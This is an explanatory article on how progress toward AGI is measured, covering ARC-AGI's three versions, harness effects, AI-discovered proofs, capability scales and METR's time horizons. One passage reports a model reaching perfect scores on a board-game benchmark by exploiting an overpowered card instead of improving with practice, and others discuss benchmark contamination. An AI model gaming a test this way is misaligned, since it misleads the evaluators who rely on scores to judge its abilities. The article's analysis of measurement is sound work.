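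Larger models learn more from the same text, but Patel argues that making models bigger can't close the gap. According to the published equations relating a model's errors to its size and training data, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same performance only about tenfold.

Raw word counts probably exaggerate the gap as Chollet would measure it, because his formula counts only relevant new information. The thousandth report of the same football match, for example, adds almost nothing to a model's experience. Nobody has worked out how large the gap would be after this correction.

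Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Bach's demand "prescriptive", because it concerns how a system was made rather than what it can do. They think a good test of ability should be enough. Patel adds a commercial reason not to worry about learning efficiency. It would never be worth training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but an AI company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

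Slow learning works for common tasks, which supply plenty of examples. It works badly for a rare disease, a newly designed machine or a language with a few hundred speakers, where a system that learns slowly cannot do the job. Patel also reports that even after basic training, models need hundreds of experts to produce examples for each extra skill, including polishing Word documents. A tester can therefore ignore how much a system has read and measure how much it can now learn from a few examples. This test keeps the useful part of Bach's demand and meets the objection that the demand is prescriptive.

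### Do evolution and schooling count as training?

Any comparison with people also depends on when a person's training begins. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but by age 16 has also spent roughly 93,000 waking hours watching things move, judging distances and perhaps riding in cars. Including those hours makes the training more than 4,600 times as long. Even with those hours counted, Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager.

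Others treat evolution as a very long period of training. Patel replies that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to hold the contents of a trained model, the largest of which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good method of learning and the right goals, while detailed knowledge still comes from each person's life. But a small amount of inherited knowledge may replace a lot of data. A baby that expects objects to keep existing when they are out of sight doesn't have to learn this from millions of examples.

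In Chollet's formula, anything inherited counts as a prior. ARC Prize tries to make comparisons fair by building its games only from knowledge it considers innate in people, such as basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. This avoids rewarding people for their education, but it doesn't show how much equivalent knowledge a machine already has, or how the machine acquired it.

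Schooling counts as experience. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan notes that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He doesn't conclude that they are more intelligent than adults of the past, since humanity has gathered more knowledge and changed what it teaches. Schools train skills into children much as developers train them into machines, which supports Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Heavy training therefore can't by itself disqualify a machine, because fifteen years of education would then disqualify a person too.

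### Learning that lasts

A language model doesn't keep what it learns from a prompt, because its weights normally stay fixed after training. Millière names continual learning and data efficiency as possible missing ingredients of AGI.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), considers the term "continual learning" redundant. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that because the world is so much more complex than any system in it, no amount of advance training could be enough, and a system must keep correcting its rough approximation of the world. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material damages what it learned earlier. Sutton calls this "totally curable", but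 he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning, and have yet to show one at the scale of today's leading models.

Researchers have begun to test whether notes can replace lasting changes to the model. Epoch AI had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly while keeping notes. According to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised something so obscure, and because it is card-based and needs little spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models showed little sign of learning from experience. They did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert players.

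By October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen had reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Finding the card took some skill, but a perfect score doesn't show that the model improved with practice, which the benchmark is meant to measure. One game is also a narrow basis for judging learning in general. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) is broader, with 134 realistic tasks in six fields that test whether models keep improving as they interact with their surroundings.

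Henry Molaison's case is an argument against making continual learning a strict requirement for AGI. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Most people would hesitate to say that he had lost his general intelligence, but he could not have learned a new profession. His case suggests that a system without lasting learning can reason broadly at any given moment but can't do everything a person can over a year. Requiring continual learning therefore makes sense if AGI is defined by learning or by the ability to do whole jobs, but not if it is defined by solving unfamiliar problems within a single session.

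### How new is new enough?

A task can be more or less new to a system. For a system trained only on chess, a position it has never seen is slightly new. A game with the pieces' starting squares shuffled is newer, because memorised openings stop working. A game with an invented piece and a larger board is newer still, followed by a card game with bidding and then a salary negotiation. A system that manages the first three and fails the last two can clearly handle some untrained tasks, but nothing in the sequence marks where real novelty begins.

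ARC Prize had to choose such a point when it designed its games. Its rule of thumb compares the lengths of the programs needed to solve them. Suppose two games each take a 1,000-line program. If a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two combined, so 1,000 lines or fewer, the games are probably too similar. If the shortest joint program takes 1,100 lines, the games are different enough. The rule is sensible and can be applied consistently, but a designer could equally well have set the cutoff at 40% or 60%.

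A test can also stop being novel even if nobody leaks it. A developer can have a model write puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble one from training. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. This shows that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how many such puzzles the model had trained on.

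*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes that under Chollet's definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree. ARC Prize sets a threshold at human learning efficiency, which is less arbitrary than most because testers can measure how people learn. They still have to decide which people to measure, on what tasks and after how much practice. For instance, they might require a system to play a newly invented card game as well as the median adult after both have played 20 games. Choosing 10 games, or a more unusual game, would be just as defensible and could reverse the result.

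## What have tests on unfamiliar tasks shown?

ARC-AGI is the longest-running attempt to measure how well machines handle unfamiliar tasks. Chollet began this series of benchmarks in 2019, alongside his theory of intelligence. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and people can solve them without practice. Each version was very hard for the AI systems available when it came out. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 85% on all three versions, but ARC Prize, which runs the series, does not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI.

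### Version 1: finding a rule from a few examples

A task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result cell by cell, and gets two attempts.

One task uses four-by-four grids. In the first grid of each pair, most cells are blue, red, green or yellow, and the rest are black. The second grid is the same, except that colours have replaced the black cells. Comparing the pairs shows that every row and column in the second grid has each of the four colours exactly once, as in a small sudoku. If a row already has blue, red and green, its black cell must become yellow. The next task might be to extend a line until it hits a wall, so knowing the sudoku rule wouldn't help.

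Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that the tasks draw only on "core knowledge", such as simple counting and the idea of an object, which children typically acquire before age four. Two people who tried the private tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

Language models barely improved in four years, from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. Programs built for the yearly contest did better. The 2020 winner scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The main advance was test-time training, in which a model briefly adjusts its weights using each puzzle's examples before answering.

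In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It was an early reasoning model, meaning it wrote out many intermediate steps before answering and could correct mistakes along the way. Building larger models had raised scores by five points in four years, and reasoning added most of the rest. This is good evidence that reasoning models could handle new puzzles in a way that earlier models couldn't. But OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the hidden puzzles had new rules but a familiar format.

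### Version 2: harder puzzles and contaminated models

ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning, often with rules that build on one another. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a task, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

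Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so teams can't use the largest commercial models. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won with a score of 24%, using a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test, so his system is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

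Another leading entry shows how much human preparation can go into such a system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open-source language model that independently write and test small programs to transform the grids. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many separate choices in design and training. The individual puzzles were new to the system, but its developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect. Under Chollet's theory, a system earns full credit only for tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

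ARC Prize suspects that commercial models had a different advantage because they had trained on many similar puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code, even though the prompt showed the grids only as rows of numbers. The model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC-AGI material. Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much such training raised the scores. High scores on the first two versions are therefore weaker evidence of transfer, but the finding doesn't show that the models' reasoning is fake.

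Some very small systems also score surprisingly well. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 adjustable numbers and learns from each puzzle alone. It has no earlier training, so it can't have memorised anything, yet it solves 20% of version 1 and 4% of version 2. Case and Danger built a program from hand-written search methods, with no neural network, that scored 13.33% on the public tasks of version 2 (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Neither system can hold a conversation or write an email, so a system can be good at finding rules in coloured grids without being general in any ordinary sense.

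### Version 3: games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a new format, simple video games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player who knows none of this might press a key, see a shape move and guess that it's the character they control. They then have to learn which cells block the way, what the other moving shapes do and what counts as winning. Version 3 therefore tests exploration and goal-setting, which the earlier versions left out because their examples contained all the information needed. The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it. Later levels require players to combine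 what they have learned.

ARC Prize scores players by the number of actions they take, because a system that tries everything until something works hasn't learned much. For each level, it divides the number of actions people needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25% for the level. Testers stop a run at five times the human number, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the marks and the first a fifteenth.

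A system that finished every level but used about 26% more actions than people would score roughly 62.7%, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a system solved that share of the games.

The human numbers come from tests on about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who completed that level, so it describes a fairly successful player. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of the games doesn't mean that a typical person could, and many people would score well below 100%.

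At the March launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The models did fail at games that untrained people could solve, but ARC Prize had designed the games to be easy for people and hard for AI. The scores therefore show that there was a gap, but they don't measure how wide it would be on an ordinary selection of new tasks.

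### What the model remembers between moves

OpenAI thought the harness caused some of the failures. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled that Sol did so badly at simple games when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past actions and some brief notes, but it had to reconstruct the plans and discoveries behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

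OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the older history instead of deleting it. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses and explains their purposes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is meant to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. It gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" is meant to show how well a model can do with the memory system designed for it. It uses features that the model's developer supplies to keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

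The table compares GPT-6 Astra's two scores from September 2026 with earlier results and with the December results that Faisal reports. All the scores are for private games.

| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
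| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. She also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

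Constantin is right about the comparison, but her headline is overstated. When both models used the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's two changes, which resemble the adapter, brought Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. The adapter lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself, as the human testers could, and contains no hints about the games.

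The standard harness still measures something useful, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and a system that often forgets why it did something will struggle in longer projects. Astra appears to learn these games very well when other software preserves its reasoning, but considerably less well when it has to choose what to write down.

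Other harnesses give the model much more help. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. Claude models using Schema reached about 99% on the public games, months before Astra did so on the private ones. But anyone can study the public games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released software that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people had made.

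An earlier experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows how poorly such preparation can transfer. Researchers designed harnesses while able to see three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize staff had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved. They now think leading models either fail to grasp a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person.

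Astra seems to have done this by inventing a compact notation, something like algebra, which it used in its notes to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For the maze, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others to deal with combat and predict where the patrols would go. None of these tools would have existed before Astra played the games, so this is the best evidence in the series that a model can build a new skill from very little experience.

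The score ignores the cost of reasoning between moves, which limits the comparison with people. Astra learned from fewer moves than the human testers but cost much more. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The scores also don't show how Astra became so good at unfamiliar games. It may have become better at learning in general, or it may have trained on many similar games, which a developer could generate automatically. ARC Prize made it harder to benefit from such training by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. But a model can still train on a wide variety of invented games without seeing any of the private ones, and outsiders can't inspect all of a commercial model's training data.

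The 2026 contest offers a partial check, since teams had to publish the code of winning entries and run them offline. Tufa Labs won on version 3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, used no training on the test games. It tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files. These results make it less likely that success depends on one company's secret training data. But the entries involved a lot of preparation for this particular benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence of how a system would handle a kind of task its developers hadn't expected.

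### Why a full score isn't AGI

When ARC Prize launched version 3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The games all have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Interviewing for a job, caring for a sick child and starting a business have none of these properties. ARC Prize's definition of AGI also covers every skill a human can acquire, but small puzzle games involve very few of them.

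The series was always meant to find what AI still can't do. In December 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is why ARC Prize replaces each version once AI systems master it. The goal in Chollet's proposal has stayed the same, even if critics could call the replacements moving the goalposts. Each benchmark only shows one way of falling short of that goal.

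Nobody could be sure that his condition had been met, though, because failing to think of another such task doesn't prove that none exists. The condition is also very strict. A system that could do almost everything people can would still not meet it if it failed at one easy but unusual task. People would probably struggle with some tasks that another intelligent species found easy, but few would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

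The gaps have been closing faster. It took five years for o3 to score 87.5% on version 1, but under six months for Astra to score almost full marks on version 3. Better models are an obvious reason, but ARC-AGI has also become famous enough that four leading companies were reporting scores on it by 2025, which gives them a motive to prepare for each new version.

ARC Prize hopes to release version 4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" by setting tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The first three versions defined in advance what counted as a correct answer or a win, but a grader of inventions has to judge whether an idea is both new and useful. The designers will also have to find a form of invention that ordinary people can manage in a short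 session, or the test will no longer be easy for people.

### Proofs that nobody had written

New mathematics is useful evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks. If nobody had solved a problem before, test designers couldn't have accidentally leaked the answer and the model couldn't have memorised a proof.

One example is the cycle double cover conjecture, which GPT-5.6 Sol proved in 2026. Take any network of points joined by links in which removing a single link never cuts one part off from another. The conjecture says that every such network has a set of closed loops in which each link belongs to exactly two loops. In a cube, for example, the edges are the links and the outlines of the six faces are the loops, because each edge lies on exactly two faces. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture since the 1970s.

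In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he discovered with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It describes where a particular function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the work extends to a broader version of the hypothesis. Faisal mentions a third result, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

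These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read, because generations of mathematicians had much of the same literature and did not find the answers.

The mathematical results are weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar fields. Mathematics is one of the areas in which models have had the most training, and software can check a formal proof exactly. Chollet and colleagues expect reasoning models to do best under these conditions. People had also stated the problems precisely and decided that they were worth solving. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his result doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

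Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring in both the proofs and version 3. The comparison is reasonable, but Sol's record suggests that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored 7.8% on games that members of the public solved in about eight minutes, a gap that would be astonishing in a person. Better memory improved its results but didn't bring them near the human baseline.

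A smaller discovery comes from history, a field with no exact way to check answers. According to AI Forecast Ledger, a history professor reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to identify the creator of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook held at Yale's Beinecke Library. The model used public sources and found an archival source that was new to scholars. It had to choose where to look and what to count as good evidence, as a historian would. However, this is a single success that someone chose to report, so it doesn't show how often the model names the wrong person.

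### Could a machine have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model trained only on knowledge available up to about 1911 could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The test would require a real discovery, but one whose answer is already known.

The test's main advantage is its cut-off date. Nobody can be sure what was in an ordinary model's training data, but here all the permitted text was written before the answer existed. Physicists could also judge the result without waiting for new experiments, because they already know the theory and how well it works.

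Much of the material for general relativity was available in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein saw that these belonged together and found equations that fitted them. If a model did the same from the same material, it would be hard to deny that it could form a new idea and not just apply old ones.

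Success would be more impressive if the question gave away less of the answer. Asking a model to explain gravity as the curvature of space and time would give away the central idea. Asking it to make gravity consistent with special relativity would give away less, but it would still identify the problem to work on, which Einstein had to recognise for himself. Asking only what was wrong with the physics of the day would give away the least.

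Keeping later knowledge out would also be difficult, and even one sentence about the bending of starlight could spoil the test. Old books often survive in modern editions with new introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date.

Some models trained only on old text already exist. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced a family of small models called Ranke-4B. The one with the earliest cutoff was trained on about 80 billion tokens of text from up to 1913, less than 1% of what leading models use. If a model like that failed to discover general relativity, it would most likely be because it was weak at physics. The cutoff is also slightly too late for Hassabis's purpose, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an early draft of the theory that year.

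Even a much larger model could fail and still be an AGI, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed. Success would be far more informative, although one famous theory chosen in hindsight is a small sample. Testers could also count how many other discoveries from the following decades the same model made, such as quantum mechanics and continental drift, and how many false theories it proposed with equal confidence.

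## How can AGI be placed on a scale?

An AI system can only pass or fail Hassabis's test. Many researchers prefer to treat AI ability as a matter of degree, and some think "AGI" is at most a name for one part of a continuous scale.

### More help for less supervision

One version of this view measures AI by how much it helps people. Each new system is useful for more tasks than the last and needs less supervision, but no single improvement stands out as the one that produced AGI. The essay *Please Stop Talking About AGI* (2025) comes close to this position. Its author observes that AI systems can label more data, write more code and drive for longer with less intervention, but may never run indefinitely without human guidance. They keep improving in "how much we can get for what we give". The author therefore wants people to forget the "mythical final frontier" and measure how much human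 input each useful piece of output requires.

Suppose an accountant takes eight hours to prepare a company's tax return. With one AI system, she spends four hours instructing it and correcting its work. With its successors, she spends two hours, then one, then half an hour. Each system halves the time she spends, so there is no more reason to say that AGI arrived at the step from two hours to one than at the steps before and after it.

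This ratio doesn't measure generality, though. A spam filter sorts thousands of emails with almost no human input and is still narrow AI. Anyone who uses helpfulness to track progress towards AGI also has to count the kinds of task a system can help with, which raises the same problem as counting the tasks in an economy.

Several well-known people in AI also doubt that AGI will arrive at a decisive moment. According to Scientific American, Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and he expected people to disagree about even the year it arrived. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", meaning that nothing about intelligence makes it stop there, although that level can still matter a great deal to people whose jobs are at stake.

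In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained why he expects AI to change the economy gradually. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic output figures and couldn't find them, because both spread too slowly to change the growth rate. He expects the same of AI: "I don't think that we will have this discrete change." He sees AI coding tools as part of a long speed-up that also includes search engines. In call centres he is watching for an "autonomy slider", with AI handling perhaps 80% of the work and passing the rest to people, who each supervise several AIs. Patel disagreed, arguing that a true AGI would be labour itself and could make growth jump.

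*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after some commentators called OpenAI's o3 an AGI, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and its use had immediate consequences. The essay predicts that AGI will have no such clear moment of success and no immediate consequences, because no level of ability has special significance and businesses will need decades to put AI to full use, as they did with electricity.

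Both arguments rely heavily on how slowly technology spreads. But slow adoption could follow a sudden jump in ability, so smooth economic figures wouldn't prove that ability had grown smoothly. Researchers need a scale for ability itself to find that out.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, examined nine earlier accounts of AGI and related ideas, and drew up six principles for a better one:

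1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. It doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Include mental tasks, among them learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but don't require a body.
4. Ask what a system could do, not whether anyone has put it to use, since laws and customs can delay that.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to grade.
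6. Describe the path to AGI in stages instead of defining a single endpoint.

Their scheme, called Levels of AGI, has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
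| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

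"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill being tested, so a tester would compare a system's written English only with that of adults fluent in English. In the later DeepMind procedure, Burnell and colleagues instead compare a system with a broad sample of adults. The choice of comparison group can move a system by several levels, because a beginner on the violin plays better than most adults but worse than most violinists.

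A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall.

With these levels, some disputes about whether AGI exists become disputes about which level should count as AGI, and the two sides could agree completely about what a system can do. The language models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called AGI in 2023 are at Level 1. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 fits many older definitions best, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4.

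A tester must know which tasks count and how many a system must pass before assigning it a level, but Morris and colleagues leave both questions open. They say that a level requires a certain performance on "most" tasks, but also that the necessary share will probably be very high, though below 100%. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks. It would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if the requirement is 90%, which Morris and colleagues mention only as an example.

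The levels also don't measure how far apart systems are. Stockfish has been at Level 5 since it first outplayed every human, and it would stay there however much stronger it became. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 might take one year of research or ten, and the percentiles can't be used to predict which.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. Its levels run from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works alone. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A hospital, for example, might use an Exceptional AGI only as a consultant. This complicates the helpfulness argument, because how much supervision a system gets depends partly on what its users will permit.

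### Degrees of generality

The DeepMind scheme has several grades of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is not "a binary property". They want finer distinctions because a system's breadth affects how widely it could cause harm or displace workers. Their scale starts at zero, for a system that can't do anything, and has five levels above that.

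| Level of generality | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Single speciality | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| 2: Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3: Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks that draw on different mental abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
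| 4: Majority task domain mastery | Most areas of human mental work | – |
| 5: Fully general | Every human mental task in every area | – |

The criticism is fair, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower. A driverless car performs a wider range of tasks than AlphaGo, but both fall in the "narrow" column of their scale.

The new scale is still coarse in the range that most of today's debate is about. Level 3 includes ChatGPT-3.5, the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and any later system that falls just short of mastering most areas. Placing a system at Level 4 requires counting those areas, and the result could change if someone split "science" into physics, chemistry and biology. The levels also don't specify how well a system must perform to operate "successfully" in an area.

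OpenAI has its own five-stage scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024 after the company showed it to employees. The first stage is chatbots that can hold a conversation. The second is "reasoners", which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and the third is agents that can act for a user over several days. The fourth is "innovators", which can help invent things, and the fifth is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage but close to the second.

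These are five kinds of achievement, not five amounts of one ability, and a system can reach a late stage in one field before it is reliable at an earlier stage in another. By 2026 models had proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which sounds like the work of an innovator. Yet in July the best model tested still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

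### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a continuous measure called the time horizon instead of levels. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times people on a set of tasks, mainly in software. According to the blog emptysqua.re, they earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or reach the eight-hour limit. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. AI models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit, and METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

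Suppose a model's curve shows it completing 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours, but for someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon is only 15 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against the common misreading of the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. The model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

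GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information's report on METR's November 2026 update, according to which models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

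METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The November update added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One likely reason is that timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive, so METR has to estimate some of the human times.

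### How far to trust the time horizon

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a reported 40 hours could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. The check also could not rule out an error in the trend itself if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks. They would finish sooner, making those tasks look shorter than they should.

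The same multiple of task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in the time horizon might just mean that a model has reached a range of task lengths where difficulty barely changes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of task difficulty against length alongside the horizons.

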